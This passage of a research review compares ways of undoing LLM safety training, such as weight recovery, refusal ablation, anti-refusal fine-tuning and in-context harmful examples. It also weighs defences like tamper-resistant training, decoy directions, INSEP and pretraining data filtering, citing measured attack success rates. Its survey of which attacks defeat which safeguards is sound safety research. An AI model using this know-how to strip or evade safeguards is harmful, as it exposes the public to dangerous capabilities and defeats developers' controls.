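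A high correlation shows that the model still ranks harmful texts by likelihood in much the same order, but not that it is still unlikely to produce them. If the losses on three harmful answers fell from 8, 9 and 10 to 2, 3 and 4, the correlation would be 1 even though all three answers had become far more likely. The "base" models in this study were already aligned, so the result also cannot show whether fine-tuning brought them any closer to their pretrained state.

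## Which kind of reversal matters more for risk assessment?

For most current models, an aligned checkpoint that an attacker has made compliant is probably more dangerous than the exact base model, because it keeps the skills it learned after pretraining. Exact recovery can be worse when the recovered checkpoint already has those skills, or when the safety stage removed dangerous knowledge as well as teaching the model to refuse.

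### The case for each view

Horwitz and colleagues treat exact recovery as the more serious attack, because it compromises "the entire model rather than just a subset of capabilities". A behaviour-level attack mainly changes what the attacker trains or tests for, so other effects of safety training can survive. The edited Kimi K2, for example, answered most requests for help with cyberattacks but still refused to write explicit content. Exact recovery undoes every effect of the safety stage, including any that the attacker hasn't noticed. It also does no new damage, whereas training a model to comply can make its answers worse.

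The argument is stronger if the developer also used unlearning. Getting the model to stop refusing doesn't restore the knowledge that unlearning removed, but recovering the earlier weights restores all of it.

The opposing view is that harm depends on what a model will do and how well it does it. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of defences against malicious fine-tuning, defines the attacker's goal as a model that complies with harmful requests and keeps its general capability. A model that produces harmful text but has lost its fluency or usefulness doesn't meet this goal. Restoring earlier weights is not part of the definition.

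By this standard, an attacker usually loses useful capabilities by going back to the base model. The base model has had little or no training in following instructions, using tools or reasoning through long problems, so the attacker would have to teach it these skills. The developer has already trained the released model in them.

Which view is right for a particular model therefore depends on how willing and how able its earlier checkpoint is.

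### Do base models refuse?

Some base models refuse a large share of harmful requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three small base models and to a chat version of each. The models were Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion weights), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and LLaMA 1 (7 billion). On average, the base models refused 48% of the instructions and the chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests. The researchers identified refusals by their opening phrases, so they may have missed some from the base models, whose wording is less predictable.

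In Qwen and Gemma, deleting the chat model's refusal direction from the base model's activations almost eliminated the base model's refusals. Chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism these models had already learned in pretraining. In LLaMA 1, however, deleting the direction did not stop the base model's refusals.

Readers of the post disputed where the refusals came from. Some doubted that Qwen and Gemma were base models in the traditional sense. The pretraining data for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included examples of instructions with answers and text written by earlier Qwen models. Google had filtered "unsafe" text out of Gemma 2's data. Web pages written after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can also contain its refusals, so a newer base model could learn to refuse by imitating an aligned model.

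LLaMA 1's refusals are evidence that contamination is not the whole explanation. Its web text dates from before ChatGPT, yet it refused about half the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long moral explanations of its chat version, and some were claims that the model did not understand the request or could not help. In a further test in the comments, Pythia, an older model with public training data, refused 13% of the requests. When the tester added an introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused all of them, though often by claiming to be incapable.

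Ordinary text can therefore teach a model to refuse some harmful requests, perhaps because assistants in that text often decline them. The fluent, chat-like refusals of newer base models probably come more from synthetic or contaminated data. Pythia's jump from 13% to 100% also shows that a base model's refusal rate depends heavily on the prompt, so its refusals offer little protection against an attacker who can try different prompts.

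A test from 2026 found an even wider range. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports how often three base models and their instruction-tuned versions refused 200 direct harmful requests:

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5% | 96% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 29.5% | 85.5% |

An attacker who recovered the exact base weights of Qwen3.5-9B would still have a model that refused nearly every direct request, and would need a second attack to make it useful. By contrast, the smallest OLMo 2 base model almost never refused in Labunets' test.

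Studies of the models' internals suggest a reason for the difference. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) found that in Qwen base models, the neurons involved in refusal after alignment already responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts. But *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* describes a refusal mechanism in OLMo that was built mostly in post-training. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest precursor in the base model, about twice the level expected by chance.

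Developers can also make base models safer on purpose. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes models pretrained with regular safety reflections. Attacks on an ordinary base model succeeded 9.9% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 2.9% and 1.0% for two versions trained with the reflections.

### Getting harmful answers from a base model

A base model that doesn't refuse may still be unhelpful, because it continues text instead of following instructions. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, tested whether an attacker could get around this by putting a few harmful requests and answers in the prompt as a pattern for the model to continue. The method needs no training and leaves the weights unchanged.

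They tested five base models with 7 to 70 billion weights on 240 harmful questions. For comparison, they fine-tuned the chat versions to comply. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The table gives the results for Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, where "relevance" means how well the answer fulfilled the harmful request.

| Model and method | Relevance | Technical detail | Average of all five |
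|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, request only | 3.55 | 2.02 | 3.13 |
| Base model, examples intended to align it | 1.22 | 1.49 | 3.29 |
| Base model, harmful examples | 4.22 | 3.30 | 4.20 |
| Chat model fine-tuned to comply | 3.14 | 2.28 | 3.70 |

With harmful examples in the prompt, the base model had a higher average score than the fine-tuned chat model, and the same was true for the other four base models. But the average is a poor measure of danger, because a polite refusal can be clear and contain no errors. The examples intended to align the model made it obey harmful requests least, yet they raised its average slightly because its answers scored almost 5 for clarity and factual accuracy. Relevance and detail are more informative, and the base model with harmful examples also scored highest on those.

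This is good evidence that a base model can be dangerous without any fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence that a base model is more dangerous than a compliant chat model, because the fine-tuned models received only the request, without examples to improve their answers. The experiment also used models from 2023, and it tested only single written answers, not long tasks, where later training may matter most.

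### How much skill comes from post-training?

When Horwitz and colleagues described their attack in 2024, post-training mostly changed how a chat model used what it had learned in pretraining. Reinforcement learning has since become a major source of capability. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and post-training drove the company's progress for 18 months. If so, an attacker who restored GPT-5's weights to those of the base model would lose all of that progress.

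Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. They often measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem each time, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves a problem 2% of the time and its post-trained version solves it 60% of the time. On a single attempt, the post-trained model is 30 times as likely to succeed. With 128 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, so the post-trained model loses most of its advantage.

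Real models show a similar pattern. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that base models could produce correct answers when given 128 or 1,024 attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) confirmed that trained models' lead over base models often disappears with that many attempts, but argued that the effect of training depends on what the base model can already do.

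*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that standard reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. But the paper argues that a suitable curriculum can make such problems solvable.

Even if the base model can find every answer, extra attempts help only an attacker who can recognise the right one. This is easy when software can check the result, as with a program that either runs or crashes. A novice following a laboratory procedure has no such check, and 127 wrong procedures might look as convincing as the right one.

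Long tasks also favour the post-trained model. A model that completes each step of a ten-step task correctly 90% of the time finishes the whole task on about 35% of attempts, while one that manages 50% per step finishes on about 0.1%. Post-training also teaches models to use longer reasoning. *How well does RL scale* attributes most of a reasoning model's improvement over its base model to longer chains of thought, which were about 30 times longer in its example.

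*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared official base models with the best post-trained models built with similar amounts of compute, and found that the gap between them depended on the task. A risk assessment therefore can't apply a single discount to every base model.

### The safety gap

One way to combine willingness and ability in a single number is to multiply them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, define a model's effective dangerous capability as

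accuracy × compliance rate

A model's score is its accuracy multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is the score after an attacker removes the safeguards minus the score before. A model with 80% accuracy that complies with 5% of dangerous requests scores 0.04. If an attack raises compliance to 95% without affecting accuracy, the score becomes 0.76 and the safety gap is 0.72.

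Dombrowski and colleagues measured accuracy and compliance with separate tests, because a public set of dangerous questions with correct answers would itself be a hazard. For accuracy, they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but test related knowledge. They counted the most probable of the four options as the model's answer, so that refusals would not affect the score. For compliance, they used another model to help write 1,111 open questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and an automatic judge decided whether each answer complied.

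One study used supervised fine-tuning and refusal ablation to remove the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. In the Llama family, accuracy on biology questions rose from about 55% for the model with 1 billion weights to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, but it raised compliance with harmful requests from usually below 5% to as much as 95%.

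The safety gap therefore grew with size in both families. Most of the original Llama models, large or small, scored below 0.05, so someone who tested only the released versions would have missed the increase in danger with size. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.3 was the exception, because it complied more often even before the attack.

The product probably understates how fast the danger grows with model size. With four options, random guessing gives 25% accuracy, so a model that complied every time but knew nothing would score 0.25. Correcting for guesses turns accuracies of 55% and 85% into 40% and 80%. At equal compliance, the largest model would then score twice as high as the smallest, instead of about 1.5 times as high.

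In other respects, the product may overstate the danger. It is calculated as if a model answers dangerous questions as well as the harmless ones. It also leaves out the quality of longer answers. Fine-tuning to remove safeguards lowered the ratings of the Llama models' answers to trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Refusal ablation had little effect on the ratings. The largest Llama model was too big for the standard toolkit, so the researchers fine-tuned a compressed copy and could not try ablation on it.

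The safety gap compares a released model with a version stripped of its safeguards, not with the base model. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), the researchers' own summary of the work, says the toolkit is designed for chat models and may need changes for use on base models.

### Released, stripped and base versions compared

An invented example extends the calculation to all three versions. It covers two kinds of ability: accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge, and the share of long, multi-step tasks the model completes on the first attempt.

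| Version | Compliance | Knowledge accuracy | Tasks completed | Compliance × knowledge | Compliance × tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 4% | 80% | 40% | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| Stripped of refusals | 95% | 78% | 38% | 0.741 | 0.361 |
| Base, request only | 50% | 78% | 5% | 0.390 | 0.025 |
| Base, with examples in the prompt | 90% | 78% | 5% | 0.702 | 0.045 |

On knowledge questions, the base model with examples is nearly as dangerous as the stripped model. On long tasks, the stripped model scores eight times as high as the base model because it kept almost all of its post-training skill through the attack. The base model is only slightly more dangerous than the released one.

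Changing one assumption can reverse the order. Suppose the developer also used unlearning, which cut the released model's accuracy on dangerous knowledge to 30%, and removing refusals did not restore that knowledge. The stripped model would then score 0.95 × 0.30, or 0.285. The base model with examples would still score 0.702, so exact recovery would pose the greater risk from dangerous knowledge.

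The order also changes if safety training came last and the pre-alignment checkpoint was already a skilled, instruction-tuned model, because exact recovery then gives the attacker both the skills and the compliance. If that checkpoint completed 40% of the tasks and complied 97% of the time, it would score 0.388, slightly more than the stripped model's 0.361. But real instruction-tuned checkpoints may already refuse harmful requests, as OLMo 3's did, and recovering one would then gain the attacker very little.

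### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers tested their models with the safeguards removed. Meta said it had assessed chemical and biological risks but gave no methods or results. The next month, OpenAI released gpt-oss together with a study of what an attacker could turn it into.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, started from a near-final checkpoint of the larger gpt-oss model. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train a similar model from scratch. Few people fit this description. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that many users will probably lack the skill or incentive to remove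 safeguards, and that the main concern is highly motivated attackers.

The first step was anti-refusal training, which used further reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, held up. This produced a helpful-only model, which follows instructions without refusing.

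In the second step, the researchers tried to add dangerous skills. For biology, they trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist data, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system or solves a similar puzzle to find a hidden piece of text.

The biology results show why removing refusals matters. On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after training it scored higher than human experts. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had added data for that skill. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the overall improvement in biology to the anti-refusal training and web browsing.

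In cybersecurity, the original model never refused the test questions, so removing refusals could not help. Training on the challenges raised its score on professional-level problems only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, it failed every task unless it received hints. Its typical mistakes were general ones, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. The model had already been through extensive training for such tasks, which may explain why more training made little difference.

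Repeated attempts would have helped more. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They note that this might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer, but would probably deter an attacker who needed to stay hidden on a live system.

The researchers compared the attacked models with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. If the attacked gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should be below the threshold too. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the attacked gpt-oss beat o3 by a single point on one and did worse on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the two were about equal on average. In cybersecurity,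 o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss.

OpenAI also asked outside experts to review the methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked most urgent. Its internal Safety Advisory Group then concluded that the attacked model had not reached the High threshold in either area.

The study could still have underestimated the danger, because its training data covered only some of the relevant skills, its software tools were simple, and most of its biology questions were harmless substitutes for the real tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts the basic approach, stating that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider malicious fine-tuning, but adds that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

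### Marginal risk

OpenAI also relied on an argument about marginal risk when it decided to release gpt-oss. Marginal risk is the danger a release adds to what is already available. If an attacker can download an equally capable model elsewhere, publishing another one adds little danger.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of them scored close to gpt-oss. The researchers had not fine-tuned these three models to be dangerous, so their worst-case scores would probably have been higher than those measured. The comparison is therefore more likely to overstate gpt-oss's marginal risk than to understate it.

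The marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss also depended on when OpenAI made the comparison, and would have been larger a few weeks earlier. SecureBio found that the attacked gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model on average. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the assessment, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with the attacked gpt-oss.

A weakness of the argument is that small increases add up. Suppose five developers in turn each release a model that scores 3 points higher than the best one available. Each could say that its release made little difference, but together they would have raised the best score by 15 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, meaning the total danger the model poses. They warn that even small open models might eventually reach the High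 threshold if progress continues.

Likewise, exactly recovering a secret base model adds risk only if that model is more useful for causing harm than the alternatives, which include other developers' base models and stripped versions of the same aligned model. A weight-level attack can therefore seriously breach a developer's secrecy without greatly affecting public safety.

### Helpful-only models in later assessments

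Developers also use helpful-only models to assess closed models, whose refusals could otherwise hide dangerous abilities. OpenAI used the same kind of anti-refusal training on ChatGPT agent, a closed system it released in July 2025.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a similar test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign. The helpful-only version was well below the level needed to run an operation by itself, while the fully trained version continued to refuse. The first result indicates what the model could do if its safeguards failed, and the second shows what it does with them in place. The system card for Mythos 5.1 also reports using a helpful-only version in this kind of test.

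Another Anthropic system card covers two configurations of a single model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with extra safeguards for high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted, only to a small number of trusted partners. Mythos 5 may still refuse other requests, so it is not necessarily a helpful-only model. But the same logic applies, because Anthropic treats access to a capable model without those safeguards as the main risk to control.

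A helpful-only model may not reveal the worst case. In the comments on the post by Kissane and colleagues, one reader argued that testers must fine-tune a model towards an attacker's specific goal to bring out its full abilities. Another replied that testers need to get past refusals but can do so in other ways, such as jailbreak prompts. The gpt-oss results partly support the second position, since training on hacking challenges added little and much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals. But the web-browsing training also helped, so a test that only removed refusals would have missed part of the danger.

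Helpful-only tests also start from a model that has been through post-training, so they measure the danger of behaviour-level reversal. They can miss knowledge that an earlier checkpoint had and later training removed. A developer that uses unlearning would also need to test the checkpoint from before unlearning, which requires no attack if the developer has kept the file.

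## Does a defence against one kind of reversal stop the other?

A defence against one kind of reversal usually doesn't stop the other. Defences against exact recovery protect the earlier weights, which an attacker who only wants compliance doesn't need. Even the two main behaviour-level attacks require separate defences, because a model that withstands refusal ablation can still be vulnerable to jailbreak fine-tuning. Filtering the pretraining data keeps dangerous knowledge out of the base model, which limits what any reversal can bring back, but it doesn't protect the model's refusal behaviour.

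### Hiding the earlier weights

A developer can hinder exact recovery by keeping the pre-alignment checkpoint private, by not publishing several LoRA versions of it, or by fine-tuning all the weights. With either of the last two measures, Spectral DeTuning lacks the low-rank pattern it relies on. Rounding the published weights might make that pattern harder to detect.

None of this makes the aligned checkpoint harder to change. OpenAI withheld the base weights of gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues could still train away nearly all of the model's refusals.

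Some behaviour-level defences work only if earlier weights stay secret. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) propose a quick edit that protects a finished model against refusal ablation. They assume that the attacker has no copy of the model from before the edit. If the developer has already published one, the attacker can ablate that copy instead.

### Training a model to survive fine-tuning

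Tamper-resistant training tries to make refusal persist when someone trains the model further. The best-known method, TAR, comes from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). It simulates attacks while the defender is still training. In each round, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers, checks whether the attacked copy still prefers refusals, and adjusts the original so that the next attacked copy will prefer them more. If θ stands for the model's weights and A(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, the training reduces

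L_refuse(A(θ)) + λ L_retain(θ)

The first term is low when the attacked copy is more likely to refuse than to comply. The second is low when the original keeps its ordinary abilities. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Another method, SEAM, makes harmful training damage the model. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest. Let g_h be the gradient for harmful answers and g_b the gradient for harmless ones. A small training step of size η on harmful answers changes the loss on harmless answers by about

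−η⟨g_h, g_b⟩

SEAM trains the model until the gradients of the harmful and harmless losses, g_h and g_b, point in roughly opposite directions, so a fine-tuning step that lowers the harmful loss raises the harmless loss. For example, if g_h is (3, 4) and g_b is (−3, −4), then ⟨g_h, g_b⟩ is −25, and a step of size 0.01 raises the harmless loss by about 0.25. The attacker gets a model that complies with more harmful requests but performs worse on other tasks.

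The TAR paper concluded that its method was the first to remain robust under the tests it considered. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites two later studies in which TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and also damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), the inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but in tests by other researchers even the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps.

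Each step usually processes a batch of examples, so the gap between those two figures is smaller than it looks. With 16 examples in a batch, 500 steps would cover 8,000 examples. The more serious problem is that small changes to an attack can defeat a defence that looked robust.

### Simple attacks on fine-tuning defences

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, May 2026) examines whether an attacker needs fine-tuning at all. TAR and SEAM guard against a model learning harmful behaviour, but a pretrained model already has much of the relevant knowledge. The researchers therefore tried refusal ablation and prefilling, which forces the model to begin its answer with compliant words.

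Ablation was the much stronger attack on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The table shows the attack success rate before and after ablation. This rate is the share of harmful requests to which the model gave an answer that an automatic judge considered harmful.

| Set of harmful requests | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
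| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave little protection. TAR gave more, but it lowered the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test to 47%, compared with 68% for the undefended model. TAR's HarmBench result is also doubtful, since the paper's appendix gives 77% instead of 33% for what appears to be the same attack.

All these rates are for an attacker who tries up to 96 edits on each request and succeeds if any works. A single edited model would answer fewer requests. For SEAM on BeaverTails, one randomly chosen edit succeeded 4% of the time, 20 edits 39% and the full set 73%. An attacker would choose an edit with some care, so the rate for one good edit is probably between 4% and 73%.

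Young cites higher figures from the same paper, in which ablation still succeeded 79–98% of the time on models defended against fine-tuning, compared with 99% on the undefended model. Those figures come from a separate experiment on Llama 3.1, where ablation succeeded on 83% of BeaverTails requests against TAR, compared with 26% in the other experiment. Kuo and colleagues used a different automatic judge for the Llama 3.1 experiment, which may explain much of the difference. Ablation got past these defences in both experiments, but the estimates of how much TAR helps differ widely.

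The second experiment is still useful because it ran both kinds of attack on the same models. It also included abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), the researchers' own defence. ART repeatedly simulates an ablation during training and adjusts the weights to make harmful answers less likely in the ablated model.

| Defence | Success of fine-tuning | Success of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
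| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART reduced the success rate of ablation by 34 percentage points but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR helped against both attacks, but ablation still succeeded on two thirds of the requests. ART also made a small Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from 0%.

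### Hiding or spreading the refusal direction

Most ablation attacks have to estimate the refusal direction before deleting it. A defender can train the model to keep refusing without that direction, or can make the estimate inaccurate.

Young lists strong results for the first approach. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), which deletes the direction during training, cut attack success on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 from 53% to 10%. Another method, which deletes the direction at random, cut attack success by about 95%. A third method trains the model on longer refusals, which spread the signal over many words. Ablation then lowered refusal by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% in unprotected models.

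Hiding the refusal direction has had mixed results. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) replaces the activations that lead to refusal with random stand-ins and corrects the later parts of the network so that they still respond properly. After ablation, the protected Llama 3 model scored only 2.16 points higher on refusal than the unprotected one. The gain for Gemma 2 was 14.70 points, but the defence also damaged its usefulness more than Llama 3's.

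The decoy method of Muhamed and colleagues spoils the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction more directly. It repurposes a few neurons that matter little to the model so that harmful prompts make them produce a large signal perpendicular to that direction. If the real refusal signal has a strength of 1 and the decoy has a strength of 10, the attacker's estimate has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the real direction, so the attack mostly targets the decoy.

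On Llama 3, the decoys cut the success rate of standard ablation from 85% to 1.8%, and that of an automated tool that searches through many possible edits from 88.7% to 18%. But an attacker who re-estimated the direction after each deletion succeeded up to 65% of the time. This adaptive attack also succeeded 58% of the time against the most robust of the other defences, and 75% of the time against circuit breakers, a method that trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text.

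ReFAT's headline result carried over poorly to another test. In the same experiments, standard ablation succeeded only about 4% of the time against ReFAT on Llama 3, an even lower rate than in its original result. But the automated tool succeeded 85% of the time, almost as often as on the undefended model. On Mistral 7B, even standard ablation succeeded 58% of the time. The protected Llama model also answered only 60% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, down from 95%.

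### Removing the signal itself

A more recent defence tries to leave the attacker with nothing useful to estimate. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, measure how well a model's activations separate harmful from harmless prompts along the refusal direction:

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless prompts along that direction, and v₁ and v₂ are their variances. If the averages are 4 and 0 and both variances are 1, d is 8. If the averages are only 1 apart, d falls to 0.5 and the two groups overlap heavily. INSEP trains the model to reduce d while preserving its refusals and its normal answers, so refusal has to come from some other feature of the activations.

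The researchers compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models, using prefilling and four kinds of ablation as attacks, and scored harm from 0 to 1. On Qwen2.5 7B, average harm over the five attacks was about 0.08 with INSEP and 0.50 without any defence. Truong's aliases had the lowest average, 0.06, but only because they had damaged the model so that just 53% of its answers addressed the question.

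INSEP has not been tested against every relevant attack. The attackers' prompts came largely from the same sources as INSEP's training prompts, and nobody optimised a new direction on the defended model. Every ablation in the comparison also relied on an estimated refusal direction. The optimised edit that Young tested on newer models doesn't need one, so it might bypass INSEP and similar defences.

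INSEP could also be vulnerable to a combined attack, because it freezes the model's weights and adds a LoRA correction. If a developer protected several copies of one hidden model separately and published them all in merged form, Spectral DeTuning might recover the unprotected model, which the attacker could then ablate in the ordinary way. None of these studies tested this attack.

### Why ablation defences don't stop fine-tuning

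Brugere and colleagues also tested the defences against a short fine-tuning attack on a Llama model with 1 billion weights. INSEP had cut the harm score under the worst ablation from 0.83 to 0.15, but it cut the score under fine-tuning only from 0.73 to 0.72. All seven defended models scored within 0.07 of the undefended one, and four scored higher.

This result comes from one small model, but it agrees with what Kuo and colleagues found for ART on a larger one. A simple explanation is that fine-tuning doesn't require the attacker to know where refusal comes from. It changes whatever weights produce refusal, including any that carry the refusal signal because of a defence.

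*Fool's Gold* (2026) instead assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusal. It trains the model so that, according to Young's summary, most of its answers to hazardous requests are false once refusal is gone. This could make the model useless to a novice who can't check the answers. It would presumably not help if the attacker recovered the weights from before that training, since those would still produce the real answers.

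### Filtering the pretraining data

All the defences above leave dangerous knowledge somewhere in the weights. Filtering is meant to keep the model from learning it, by removing documents on chosen topics before pretraining. If it works, even a perfect copy of the base model lacks that knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models had the same design and were each trained on 550 billion tokens of text, but some of the training sets excluded documents related to biological threats. The researchers used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those classified as safe. Filtering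 took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The researchers then tested the models with harmless questions about related biology. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer gave a score of 46%, far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also tested whether the models gave the right answer a high probability without seeing the alternatives. On this second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss of general ability.

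The researchers also attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing topics, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long as models with defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, but the filtered models learned nothing about the missing topics from it.

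None of these models had been through ordinary instruction tuning, so the filtered ones without added defences also show what an attacker would get by perfectly restoring the original weights of a fine-tuned model built on the same data. The attacker would get a base model that knew little about the filtered topics. The experiment did not test refusal, and filtering gives no reason to expect that refusal would be harder to remove.

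### How much has to be removed?

OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. The company filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. To measure the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues removed refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without this reduction, and then compared the two. They performed similarly on both general and biology tests, so the researchers concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect.

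This is compatible with the controlled experiment, because halving a dataset leaves many facts in it. A fact that appeared in 1,000 documents may still appear in 500. The two OpenAI models could also have differed in other ways that hid a small effect. Casper and colleagues take the evidence so far to mean that filtering works best when it removes a whole technical field. It has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and for simple tendencies such as toxic language.

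Cybersecurity is a harder case because the knowledge needed to attack a system overlaps with the knowledge needed to write and defend software. In October 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) describes as an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

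The model's failure rate on that test therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But the filtered model still scored 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor, so it kept about five sixths of the improvement. An attacker who removed its refusals would still have a far better hacking tool than the previous version. The scores also don't show how easily further training could restore the lost skill.

### Training the knowledge back in, or looking it up

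Critics of filtering can reply that an attacker may put back whatever the developer removed. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and point out that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The real obstacle may be finding suitable training text, and they consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that is. The gpt-oss comparison gives a little evidence on this. Wallace and colleagues suggest that if halving the biology data made no difference, attackers may not gain much quickly by training the model on more biology text.

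Letting the model look the information up is easier. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing each answer. The filtered models did well, though they could not have answered from memory. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

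The researchers add that someone who can find the right document could also read it without a model, so the model may contribute little. This argument is strongest for simple facts. On a long project, a model that knows the field might choose better documents and notice mistakes in them, as a human expert would. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

### Which defence works against which reversal?

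In the table below, "tested" marks a result from one of the studies above, "expected" marks an inference from how the attack works, and "untested" marks a combination that none of these studies measured.

| Defence | Weight-level reversal | Distribution-level reversal | Jailbreak fine-tuning | Refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the earlier weights private | Expected: prevents downloading, but not theft or computation from other versions | Expected: removes the outputs an attacker would check against | Tested: no protection for gpt-oss | Expected: no protection |
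| Publishing only one LoRA version, or fine-tuning all the weights | Expected: blocks Spectral DeTuning | Untested | Expected: no protection | Expected: no protection |
| Tamper-resistant training | Untested | Untested | Tested: some protection from TAR, very little from SEAM | Tested: weak, with widely varying results for TAR |
| Hiding or spreading the refusal direction | Untested | Untested | Tested: almost no protection in one small model | Tested: often strong against standard ablation, much weaker against adaptive attacks |
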